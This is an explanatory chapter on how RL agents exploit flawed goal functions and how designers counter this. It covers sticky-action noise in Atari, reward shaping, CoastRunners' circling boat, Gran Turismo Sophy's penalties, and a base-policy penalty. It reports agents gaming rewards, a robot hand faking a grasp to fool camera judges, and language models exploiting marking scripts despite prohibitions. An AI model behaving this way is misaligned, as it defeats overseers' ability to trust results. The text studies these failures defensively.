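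Delaying inputs by a random time is an alternative to sticky actions, but the agent can't cancel a delay. Machado and colleagues give the example of *Q\*bert*, where one wrong hop sends the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before it lands on an edge, and the old input will very probably have stopped by the time it lands. With a random delay, the old input continues until the delay is over and may carry the player off.

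They then repeated the comparison with $\varsigma = 0.25$:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, noise | Sarsa, no noise | Sarsa, noise | DQN, no noise | DQN, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
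| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With the noise, the Brute lost 96 percent of its score at *Asterix* and 90 percent at *Space Invaders*. DQN never lost more than 11 percent, and in two games it scored very slightly higher. Sarsa lost up to 19 percent, so the noise can also lower the score of an agent that uses what's on the screen.

The researchers gave the Brute a fair chance to adapt by letting it estimate how often each input led to each result. This didn't help much, because a single stuck input produces a new screen and puts the game on a branch the Brute has probably never visited. The experiment is strong evidence that sticky actions expose memorising, but only indirect evidence about exploits, because the scores in the table don't show whether an agent used a glitch.

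### Counting the exact frames in an exploit

How well an exploit survives the noise can be worked out from its timing. Suppose it needs $k$ changes of input, each on one exact frame. Pressing a button is one change and letting it go is another. The game carries out each change on time with probability $1 - \varsigma$, so the whole exploit works with probability

$$(1 - \varsigma)^k.$$

With $\varsigma = 0.25$, the chance that every input change takes effect on time is about 5.6 percent for 10 changes and 0.3 percent for 20. A tool-assisted run that needs 100 exactly timed changes would work in about three of every ten trillion attempts.

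Many tricks are less demanding. If each change may take effect on any of $w$ consecutive frames, the agent can send the new input on the first of them and keep sending it. The change then fails only if the game ignores it $w$ times in a row, which has probability $\varsigma^w$. The exploit as a whole works with probability

$$(1 - \varsigma^w)^k.$$

| Frames allowed for each change | 10 changes | 20 changes |
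|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% |

An exploit with ten steps, each with a three-frame timing window, still succeeds 85 percent of the time with noise. A person would find that timing demanding, since three frames last only a twentieth of a second. Noise therefore blocks long exploits that need exact timing, but not those that tolerate small timing errors.

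Control noise also fails to block short exploits. Suppose the courier in Lantern Hill runs at the wall, passing pixels 95 and 98, and the blast must catch him on pixel 98. If it comes a frame earlier, it throws him from pixel 95 to 107, where the program detects that he is inside the wall and pushes him out. If it comes a frame later, he has already run into the wall. He must therefore drop the bomb on one exact frame. If he can jump at any time within several frames, the bomb drop is the only input that needs exact timing, and the trick works nearly three times in four with the usual noise. A person might practise for days to hit that frame, but an agent that reads the screen on every frame only has to learn which frame it is.

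These figures are for a single attempt. If failing carries no penalty, an agent can try again, and an exploit that works 5.6 percent of the time is more likely than not to succeed within 12 attempts. An agent that watches the screen can also notice that an input stuck and correct for it before going on, which is impossible when replaying a memorised sequence.

The reward for success also matters, because training favours the strategy with the highest average score. Suppose an agent can earn 1,000 points by ordinary play or attempt an exploit that earns 100,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. The exploit has the higher average if it works more than once in a hundred attempts. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, an exploit that needs 16 exact changes still meets that threshold, since $0.75^{16}$ is just over 1 percent, but one that needs 17 does not, since $0.75^{17}$ is about 0.75 percent. Noise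 can therefore make an exploit rare in testing and still leave it with the highest average score. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to find the exploit before it can prefer it, and noise makes a first success much less likely.

### Random starts and random frame skips

Before sticky actions, researchers had tried other ways of adding randomness. The simplest was to make the agent wait a random number of frames, usually up to 30, before it took control. Another was to start each test from a random moment in a recording of human play. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, made each input last for a random number of frames.

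| Method | What it randomises | What a memorising agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle start | The state in which the agent takes over | Learn one sequence for each start |
| Start from human play | The same, with more varied situations | Learn one sequence for each start |
| Random frame skip | How long each input lasts | Very little beyond the first few inputs |
| Sticky actions | When each new input takes effect | Very little beyond the first few changes |

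Random starts don't change $f$ or the agent's control, so the game is deterministic once it is under way. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) used this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* to check whether trained agents ever did something unsafe, such as overheating a gun. They ran each agent from 30 idle starts of different lengths. Because the agents were also deterministic, one run from each start showed everything the agent would do from it.

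A memorising program can use the same fact by learning 30 sequences instead of one. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with either kind of random start, and that the idle moves have no effect in *Freeway*. They also warn that an agent can still exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence despite random starts, and give *Q\*bert* as an example. The million-point exploit in that game still worked in some tests that began with random idle moves.

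Another drawback of starting from human play is that someone has to choose the starting points, and the choice affects the scores. In *Pong*, the first player to 21 points wins. An agent that takes over halfway through a match can't score all 21, so its result isn't comparable with one from a full match.

Random frame skips disrupt memorised timing. In Gym, each input lasts for three, four or five frames with equal probability. After ten inputs, between 30 and 50 frames have passed, and the agent can't predict how many. The chance that all ten inputs last exactly four frames is 1 in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

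This method leaves a different loophole, because a new input always takes effect at once and the agent can react perfectly on any frame when it may choose one. If a glitch needs only one press when a particular picture is on the screen, the agent can perform it every time, provided the picture appears on one of those frames. The agent also can't respond to anything that happens while an input is running, which can hurt ordinary play. Giacobbe and Kroening compare sticky actions to the imperfect timing of a human player, who can't reliably press a button on a particular frame. This similarity is an advantage of sticky actions when researchers want to compare agents with people.

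### Noise in simulated robots

Roboticists had used noise against a similar problem in the 1990s. In evolutionary robotics, researchers test many control programs, keep the best, change them slightly and test again. This is slow on a real robot, so they often use a simulation. But every simulation contains errors, and the process keeps any control program that scores well because of them. The winner may then fail on the real robot, a problem known as the reality gap.

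In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the claim that careful modelling with a proper treatment of noise could overcome the problem. They based their simulation on measurements of a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and ambient light sensors.

Noise helps because it hides details that exist only in the simulation. Suppose a simulated sensor returns exactly 512 whenever the robot is 30 millimetres from a wall. A control program might turn left at 512 but not at 511 or 513. If random noise spreads the readings between 500 and 524, this rule fails in the simulation too, so the researchers don't have to discover the failure on the real robot. A program that turns whenever the reading is above 450 still works.

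*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* describes the results of Jakobi's team and an earlier group as confirming the intuitive expectation that a simulation should match real conditions closely. By that standard, more noise isn't always better, because noise that removes one false clue can supply another. Suppose a simulated robot drives straight at a wall and gets equal readings from its left and right sensors. Heavy noise will soon make one reading larger, and the robot will turn away. A program could come to depend on that noise, and a real robot with steadier sensors might then stay facing the wall.

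Roboticists can measure how noisy a real sensor is and copy the figure. Atari researchers have no such noise to measure, because the console itself was predictable. They could try to match human timing, but $\varsigma = 0.25$ is mainly a convention. That value sharply reduced the Brute's scores and left DQN's almost unchanged, which is a practical reason to keep it but doesn't show that it is the right amount of noise to stop any particular exploit.

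### Scores and rankings under noise

If noise changed which agent scored higher, old comparisons between agents would be suspect. In *Dopamine*, a description of Google's software for such experiments, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) trained DQN and a later agent, Rainbow, with and without sticky actions, keeping the other settings the same. The noise usually lowered scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with it in *Space Invaders*. Rainbow outscored DQN both with and without the noise.

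In another comparison, the ranking of agents did change. With their inventors' published settings, an agent called C51 was far ahead of three others at *Seaquest*. With Dopamine's standard settings, which include sticky actions, an agent called IQN led from early on. This change can't be attributed to the noise, because the standard settings also differed in other ways, such as whether losing a life ends a training episode and how often agents try random inputs. The cleaner experiment, which covers only two agents, suggests that sticky actions lower most scores a little without overturning a clear lead.

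Agents can also learn to expect the noise. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that learns to predict the game's next picture and then practises inside its own predictions. When they added sticky actions, its predictions adjusted to allow for stuck inputs, and in most games the final results were very similar to those without noise.

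Two agents of the same general kind did much worse in a more recent test. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) trained DreamerV3 and STORM on four Atari games with several kinds of added uncertainty. When the game replaced the agent's input with a random one 30 percent of the time, DreamerV3's average score at *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, fell from 60.7 to 8.7. Both agents lost more than half their average score in each of the four games.

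This noise is harsher than sticky actions, though the two rates look similar. *Breakout* has four possible inputs, so a random replacement matches the intended one a quarter of the time, and the game carries out a wrong input on $0.3 \times 3/4 = 22.5$ percent of steps. If the agent chooses "left" for ten steps in a row, sticky actions may delay the start, but once "left" gets through, it continues without interruption. Random replacement can change the input at any step, so the chance of ten correct steps in a row is $0.775^{10}$, or about 8 percent. Barsainyan and colleagues point out that in *Breakout* one wrong movement can lose the ball at once, while a boxer in *Boxing* can retreat and recover.

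Each agent had only three training runs per condition, and some scores varied widely between runs. DreamerV3 scored 60.7 at *Breakout* without noise, with a spread of about 42 either way. It is therefore uncertain how much noise lowered the scores, but it lowered them in all eight comparisons. A researcher who reports that an agent "fails under noise" has to specify the kind of noise.

### Shortcuts that noise leaves in place

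Some unintended strategies don't depend on timing. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such strategies by altering Atari games in ways that shouldn't make the games harder. They used agents trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions at the standard 25 percent, so training favored strategies that work despite noise.

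In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down by a fixed rule, so its height shows roughly where the ball is. Agents learned a shortcut, relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The researchers changed values in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the opponent easier to beat, but its paddle no longer shows the agents where the ball is.

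The researchers compared agents with people on 15 of the altered games. IMPALA held up best of the neural-network agents that learn directly from the screen, but it still lost more than half its performance on ten of the games. Human volunteers, who had practised only the original games, improved on 13. The comparison somewhat favours the volunteers, who had 15 minutes to adjust to each altered game, while the agents could no longer learn. Still, a person would need far less time than that to work out how to cross the road in *Freeway* when all the cars have stopped.

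Sticky actions couldn't have removed the *Pong* shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball whether or not the agent's last input arrived on time, so its position is just as good a clue when the controls are noisy. It is also debatable whether the shortcut is a fault, since a tennis player who watches her opponent's racket is playing well. The agents' mistake was to rely on the clue so heavily that they played worse without it. Researchers discovered this by changing the game, not by adding noise to the controls.

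In STORI's other tests, agents got around the randomness itself. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives through a series of cities robbing banks. Barsainyan and colleagues tested a version that hid the city blocks in 75 percent of frames. DreamerV3 responded by staying near the city gates, where the added difficulty hardly mattered. It drove from one city to the next, robbed only the banks close by, and averaged 850 points, compared with 562 in the normal game. STORM explored the cities and averaged only 43 in the same version.

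In *Gopher*, the player fills in holes to protect a row of carrots. To make the game less predictable, the researchers added a 30 percent chance that an attempt to fill a hole would fail and earn nothing. The change gave the agent a new exploit. DreamerV3's average score rose from about 3,200 to 11,300, which the researchers attribute to a quirk in how they had cancelled the reward. The spread between runs was larger than the average, which suggests that one of the three runs earned most of the points. Sticky actions are less likely to create exploits because they change only the timing of inputs, not the game's rules or rewards.

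### The cost to legitimate precision

Noise affects an input the same way whether it belongs to an exploit or to the best honest play. Suppose Lantern Hill's designers built a row of crumbling platforms that takes 12 jumps to cross, and each jump has to start within two frames. With $\varsigma = 0.25$, a courier would get across with probability $(1 - 0.25^2)^{12}$, or about 46 percent. A bomb jump that avoids the platforms might need only two inputs, each with a window of five frames, and would work 99.8 percent of the time. An agent trained without noise could take either route, but training with noise would push it toward the exploit because the intended route needs more precision.

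An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, shows a similar drawback on real games. Hausknecht and Stone evolved one set of neural networks on predictable Atari games and another with some randomness. The networks trained with randomness performed much better when the controls became unreliable, but scored lower when the game was perfectly predictable. If the finished agent will always play under predictable conditions, training it with randomness may lower its score to protect against a problem it won't face.

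The makers could stop a tolerant exploit by raising $\varsigma$, but the noise soon becomes severe. To cut the success rate of a ten-step exploit with three-frame windows from 85 percent to 5 percent, they would have to raise $\varsigma$ to about 0.64. The game would then carry out a lone one-frame press barely a third of the time, and many ordinary jumps would fail too.

Even the right amount of noise doesn't separate unintended strategies from intended ones. The agent that lured enemies off the pyramid in *Q\*bert* needed only to wait and jump, and a boat that circles for points can turn a frame late and still come round. Noise makes little difference to strategies like these because they are attractive for the number of points they earn.

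## Changing the goal function to block unintended strategies

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the racing game *CoastRunners* by circling its boat for points. Control noise doesn't stop this behavior, so the agent's makers have to change what earns points.

Most people who play *CoastRunners* think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would correlate with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

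The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a wide circle and timed its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

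Besides designing goals more carefully, Clark and Amodei suggested training the agent to imitate people, nearly all of whom would head for the finish. They also suggested having people rate the agent's attempts, and thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, they suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" goal for a new one. They noted, however, that an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may conclude that the penalty is small everywhere.

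Imitation has a drawback too. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns only by copying can't do better than the examples it copies.

### A race worth 140 points or 300

An invented boat race shows what happens when the makers change the score instead. The race lasts at most 120 seconds. The boat starts beside a lagoon and needs 60 seconds to reach the finish, which earns 140 points and ends the attempt. Each circuit of the lagoon takes 6 seconds and hits three targets worth 5 points each, so a boat that circles until time runs out completes 20 circuits and scores $20 \times 15 = 300$ points.

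The table compares three possible repairs. The last column is for a boat that circles ten times and then uses the remaining minute to finish.

| Goal function | Straight to the finish | Circling throughout | Ten circuits, then the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 140 | 300 | 290 |
| Prize for finishing raised to 200 | 200 | 300 | 350 |
| 3 points deducted per second | −40 | −60 | −70 |
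| Each target counts once | 140 | 15 | 155 |

With the larger prize, the boat finishes, but only after spending a minute in the lagoon. Raising the prize further wouldn't help, because the boat can collect it just as well at the end of the race as in the middle.

Deducting points for time makes the direct route the best of the three. But if sinking also ends the attempt, a boat that rams a rock in the first second scores −3. That beats −40, so the agent learns to sink. The makers then have to add a penalty for sinking and choose its size.

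Counting each target only once works best here. The circling boat's total drops to 15, and the highest possible score is 155, which a boat earns by making one circuit and then finishing. The detour takes six seconds, which the makers could probably accept. The agent must be able to see which targets still count. This change also prevents only this exploit. If the score included 5 points each time a boat overtook a rival, a boat could drop back and pass the same rival repeatedly.

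### Adding guidance without adding a loop

Designers often add rewards to a game's goal function because the original gives an untrained agent too little to learn from. For example, an untrained agent in a boat race may never reach the finish by chance, so it learns nothing from a reward for finishing. Adding rewards along the way is called reward shaping, and it can create loops that the original goal function did not have. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

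In Klassen's example, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the makers add 3 points for every move toward the goal, a forward move earns a net 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. The agent therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the boat is to the finish. When the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra

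$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. When $\gamma = 1$, later points count in full. An agent that goes from state A to B to C and back to A then receives

$$[\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C) - \Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A) - \Phi(C)] = 0.$$

In a loop of any length, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel out. In Klassen's example, the agent would lose 3 extra points for going backward. It would lose 2 points on a round trip, as it did before anyone added a reward.

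The result covers more than loops. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can still expect after choosing input $a$ in state $s$. With the additions, this becomes $Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$. The same amount is subtracted for every input available in that state, so the best input stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the game.

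Klassen says the ideal potential of a state is the highest total a player can earn from it, because this makes learning easy. A designer who knew those totals would hardly need to train an agent, but an estimate can be enough. One example in Klassen's slides is a grid where the player loses 1 point per step and four moves in five succeed. A player eight squares from the goal needs about $8/0.8 = 10$ moves, so the designer sets the potential there to −10.

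For the boat, the potential could rise from 0 at the start to 100 just before the finish line, and return to 0 at every ending, including when time runs out. A boat that heads for the finish gains 100 points on the way and loses them when it crosses the line, so its total is still 140. A boat that circles gains a little while moving toward the finish on each circuit and loses it while moving away. It loses any remaining gain at the end, so its total is still 300.

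Shaping of this kind preserves the best policy, which in this race is to circle. It therefore prevents new loops but can't remove one that the original score already rewards. The condition about endings also matters, because if the potential reached 200 near the line and the makers forgot to reset it when time ran out, a boat could stop just short of the finish, keep nearly 200 points and beat one that crossed for 140.

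Accounts of *CoastRunners* differ on this point. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of badly designed shaping, in which hitting targets earned an extra reward on the way to the real goal. According to OpenAI, the game's own score came from hitting targets. If researchers had added target rewards to a prize for finishing, they could have replaced those rewards with a potential-based one, and finishing would have remained the best policy. Because the targets were the game's score, OpenAI would have needed a different goal.

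### The same loop in human score records

People who compete for high scores also have to deal with such loops. TASVideos accepts tool-assisted runs that aim for the maximum score, but it bans infinite scoring loops that delay completion. The site's more detailed rules from before November 2021 required runs to avoid any technique that players could repeat indefinitely to put off the ending and collect points until the counter reached its limit, such as warping backward or collecting extra lives in order to die again. A game that couldn't be completed without such a technique was not eligible for a maximum-score run.

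The older TASVideos rules also counted each item only once toward the total in a full-completion run, even if collecting it again raised the game's own progress counter.

These rules change the goal without changing the program. The circler would still see 300 on the screen, but a judge would reject the run. A judge can also recognise a loop that the rules never listed, while an agent's makers have to describe the loop precisely enough for a computer to detect it during millions of unwatched attempts. This is manageable for three targets in a lagoon, but much harder when the goal includes driving fairly.

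### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony's researchers had to define fair driving numerically for *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game. Fuchs and colleagues began with the simpler task of driving one car around an empty track. They couldn't tell from a lap time which turn of the wheel was a mistake, so they rewarded the agent for each metre of progress along the centre line. The agent learned not to brake and let the car grind along the wall in sharp bends.

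A fixed penalty for touching the wall did not solve this. When the penalty was small, the agent ignored it, and when it was large, the agent braked to a standstill to avoid any risk of contact. Fuchs and colleagues then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so the penalty for hitting a wall at 100 kilometres an hour was four times as large as at 50. With this goal, the agent beat the best human lap in all three tests, each against data from at least 28,000 players. On one track, its time was 1:15.913, compared with 1:16.062 for the fastest person.

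Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe the agent that followed, Gran Turismo Sophy, which had to race against other cars. Its reward was a weighted sum of components, with weights that the researchers tuned by hand for each track. These are the main ones:

- The agent earned points for progress along the track, but none while it was off the course, which reduced the incentive to cut corners.
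- It also paid a penalty for time off the course, usually multiplied by the square of its speed. At the Sarthe circuit, where cars go much faster and corners are easy to cut, the penalty grew only in proportion to speed, and the researchers doubled it for two difficult sections.
- Touching a wall cost points according to the time in contact and the square of the speed.
- Gaining ground on a nearby opponent earned points, and losing ground cost the same amount.
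- Collisions cost points, with extra penalties for types of contact that race officials would probably punish.

The researchers added the fourth component, a passing reward, because rewarding progress alone did not train the agent to try to win. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect points for progress without risking a crash. Because the passing reward is symmetric, it works much like a potential, and a car that lets a rival through and then passes it again gains little or nothing.

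Collisions were the hardest part. Race officials (stewards) judge each incident in context, using ambiguous rules. The game gave the agent data on whether two cars had touched, but not on who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to write formulas that assigned blame, but the more closely they modelled blame, the more aggressively the agent drove, and stewards and test drivers judged its driving much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalised the agent for every collision, even when another car ran into it.

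This description of fair driving was cruder than the formulas it replaced, but it worked better, perhaps because a detailed rule about blame leaves the agent more ways to make contact without being penalized. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties to test their effect, the agent again drove too aggressively for the stewards.

Whether the agent drove acceptably depended on its training opponents as well as its goal function. Agents that trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers also became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Training only against copies of itself left the agent unprepared for people, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier than its copies would.

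In July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced a team of four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers. The human team won by 86 points to 70, although Sophy was faster in separate time trials on all three tracks. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers had changed the training and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network and made small changes to the rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to the goal function alone. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race of the rematch, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

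*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a later agent that is still penalized for cutting corners, colliding and bouncing off barriers to change direction quickly. Each penalty covers a trick that somebody had already noticed or foreseen.

### Learning the goal from comparisons

It is often easier to recognise good driving than to define it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and his co-workers used this to train agents without a hand-written goal function. Their method repeats three steps:

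1. The agent plays, and a person watches two short clips of its play and chooses the better one.
2. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to give higher numbers to the kinds of play that the person prefers.
3. The agent trains to raise those numbers, which produces new clips to compare.

If the reward model gives clip A a total of $R_A$ and clip B a total of $R_B$, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability

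$$\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

With totals of 3 and 1, the prediction is about 88 percent. If the person chooses B, training brings the two totals closer together or reverses their order.

A person comparing a clip of the boat circling with a clip of ordinary racing would presumably choose the racing, and nobody would have to know about the lagoon in advance. But the method replaces a loophole in the score with one in the person's view of the game. In a six-second clip, a boat that hits three targets in a smooth turn could easily pass for a skilful racer.

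Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from the 2017 experiments in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Further feedback can correct this behavior once somebody notices it. A reward model can also be wrong even when the judges make no mistakes, because it has to extrapolate to situations that none of the clips showed.

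In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use AI models to automate most of the reward design. A person describes the desired driving in words, and a language model writes several possible reward functions in code. The system trains an agent on each of the most promising ones. A second model, which can process video, compares the agents in pairs. A person comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next batch of reward functions.

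Training takes a lot of compute, so the system first discards reward functions that conflict with earlier comparisons. If a function agrees with 8 of 10 earlier comparisons, its alignment score is $(2 \times 8 - 10)/10 = 0.6$. A function that agrees with all of them scores 1, and one that agrees with half, as expected by chance, scores 0.

According to Ma and colleagues, this process produced agents competitive with Sophy, whose reward function had taken experts a lot of time to design. They tested it with one car on one track, and one author gave all the human feedback. The result shows that an automated search can find a good racing reward, but not that the reward is hard to exploit. An agent that cut a corner in a way the video model failed to detect would win its comparisons, and the loophole would carry over to the next round.

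### Goals stated in words

Ma and colleagues start from the fact that people readily understand an instruction such as "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship" but can't easily turn it into a formula. Their system translates the instruction into a reward function for the driving agent, which never receives the words. An agent built on a language model can take instructions directly, so its makers could tell it to finish the race and stay out of the lagoon.

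The 2026 experiment with five versions of the instructions for programming tasks is a way to measure the effect of a prohibition. Suppose a model exploits the script on 40 out of 100 tasks after a neutral instruction and on 10 after a prohibition. Unless the model has just become better at hiding its exploits, the prohibition has prevented most of them, but the model still breaks an explicit rule on one task in ten.

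METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that such figures would also depend on the exact wording. An instruction that seems complete to its author may still leave a gap, as o1-preview's reasoning at chess suggests.

Instructions also don't change the goal function. If developers tell a model not to exploit the marking script but keep training it to pass, every undetected exploit still raises its score, so the training makes exploits more likely despite the instruction.

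### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to avoid listing every exploit is to start from a policy that already behaves acceptably and penalise the agent for departing from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this idea both to define reward hacking and to remedy it. They call the trusted policy the base policy, which might, for example, imitate human drivers.

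They argue that people choose a flawed goal function because it works for ordinary behaviour. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic. The true objective is to reduce everyone's travel time, but the designers use average speed as a substitute. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But an agent that maximised average speed learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

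Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the training reward and the true objective to have a positive correlation, $r$, in the situations that the base policy meets. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a reward does worse on the true objective than the base policy did. In the notation used for Skalse's definition, this means

$$J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Skalse's definition compares any two available policies. The newer definition depends only on whether maximising the score leaves the designers worse off than the policy they trusted did, which is closer to what they would complain about.

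The remedy is to maximise

$$J_1(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where $J_1$ is now an average reward per step. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation, together with the input it chooses there. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's shares differ from those of the base policy. To calculate it, square each of the agent's shares, divide by the corresponding share for the base policy, add up the results and subtract 1. Finally, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training reward under the base policy. A better substitute has a higher $r$ and needs a smaller penalty. If $r = 0.6$, then $\lambda = 0.8\sigma$, and if $r = 1$, there is no penalty at all.

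Take the invented race again, and divide the water into just the lagoon and everywhere else. Suppose human drivers spend 2 percent of their time in the lagoon. For a boat that spends 4 percent there,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.04^2}{0.02} + \frac{0.96^2}{0.98} - 1 \approx 0.02,$$

and its square root is about 0.14. For a boat that never leaves the lagoon, $\chi^2 = 1/0.02 - 1 = 49$, and the square root is 7. Over the 120 seconds, circling earns 2.5 points a second and finishing earns about 1.17. If the finisher visits the lagoon as often as people do, it pays no penalty, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.19 makes finishing the better choice. The designers never have to mention targets or circles.

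Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares how likely the two policies are to choose each output, not the situations the policies reach. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail over a long series of choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is almost the same as the base policy at every step, but over many steps the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a boat needs only a small change of steering at one point to enter the lagoon.

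The experiments tested both kinds of penalty in five settings: the traffic and insulin simulations, a simulated epidemic in which the agent set lockdown rules, a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot could earn extra reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made every tomato look watered. The table gives the median result on the true objective from five training runs, using the $\chi^2$ measure. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −2.28.

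| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on choices only | Penalty on situations and choices | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not tested |
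| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every setting. The chatbot row is another example of an agent gaming a learned goal. With the penalty on situations and choices, the agent beat the base policy in all four settings where the researchers tested that penalty separately. For the chatbot, the two penalties are the same, and the agent improved there too.

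The test somewhat favored the penalties, because each figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths. Picking the best strength requires a measurement of the true objective, which designers may not have in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a recommended strength from $r$ and $\sigma$, and report that the penalty on situations worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths. Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement on the true objective, but that minimum can be negative, and they show that a general guarantee of improvement is not easy to obtain.

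The epidemic results show that a cautious agent can miss most of the possible improvement. Training on the true objective raised the result from −12.26 to −2.65, while the agent with the penalty reached only −11.17. The table can't show how much of this gap comes from the penalty and how much from the flawed reward, which left out the political cost of some decisions.

The penalty discourages unfamiliar play, good or bad. A strong penalty for departing from expert play could have kept AlphaGo from choosing its surprising move of 2016. If the base policy never makes a particular move, that move's share is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a program had learned the high jump with the jumpers of 1960 as its base policy, the penalty for going over the bar backwards would have exceeded any reward for height. Designers could lower $\lambda$ to allow techniques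 like the Fosbury flop, but this would also reduce the penalty for exploits like circling in the lagoon.
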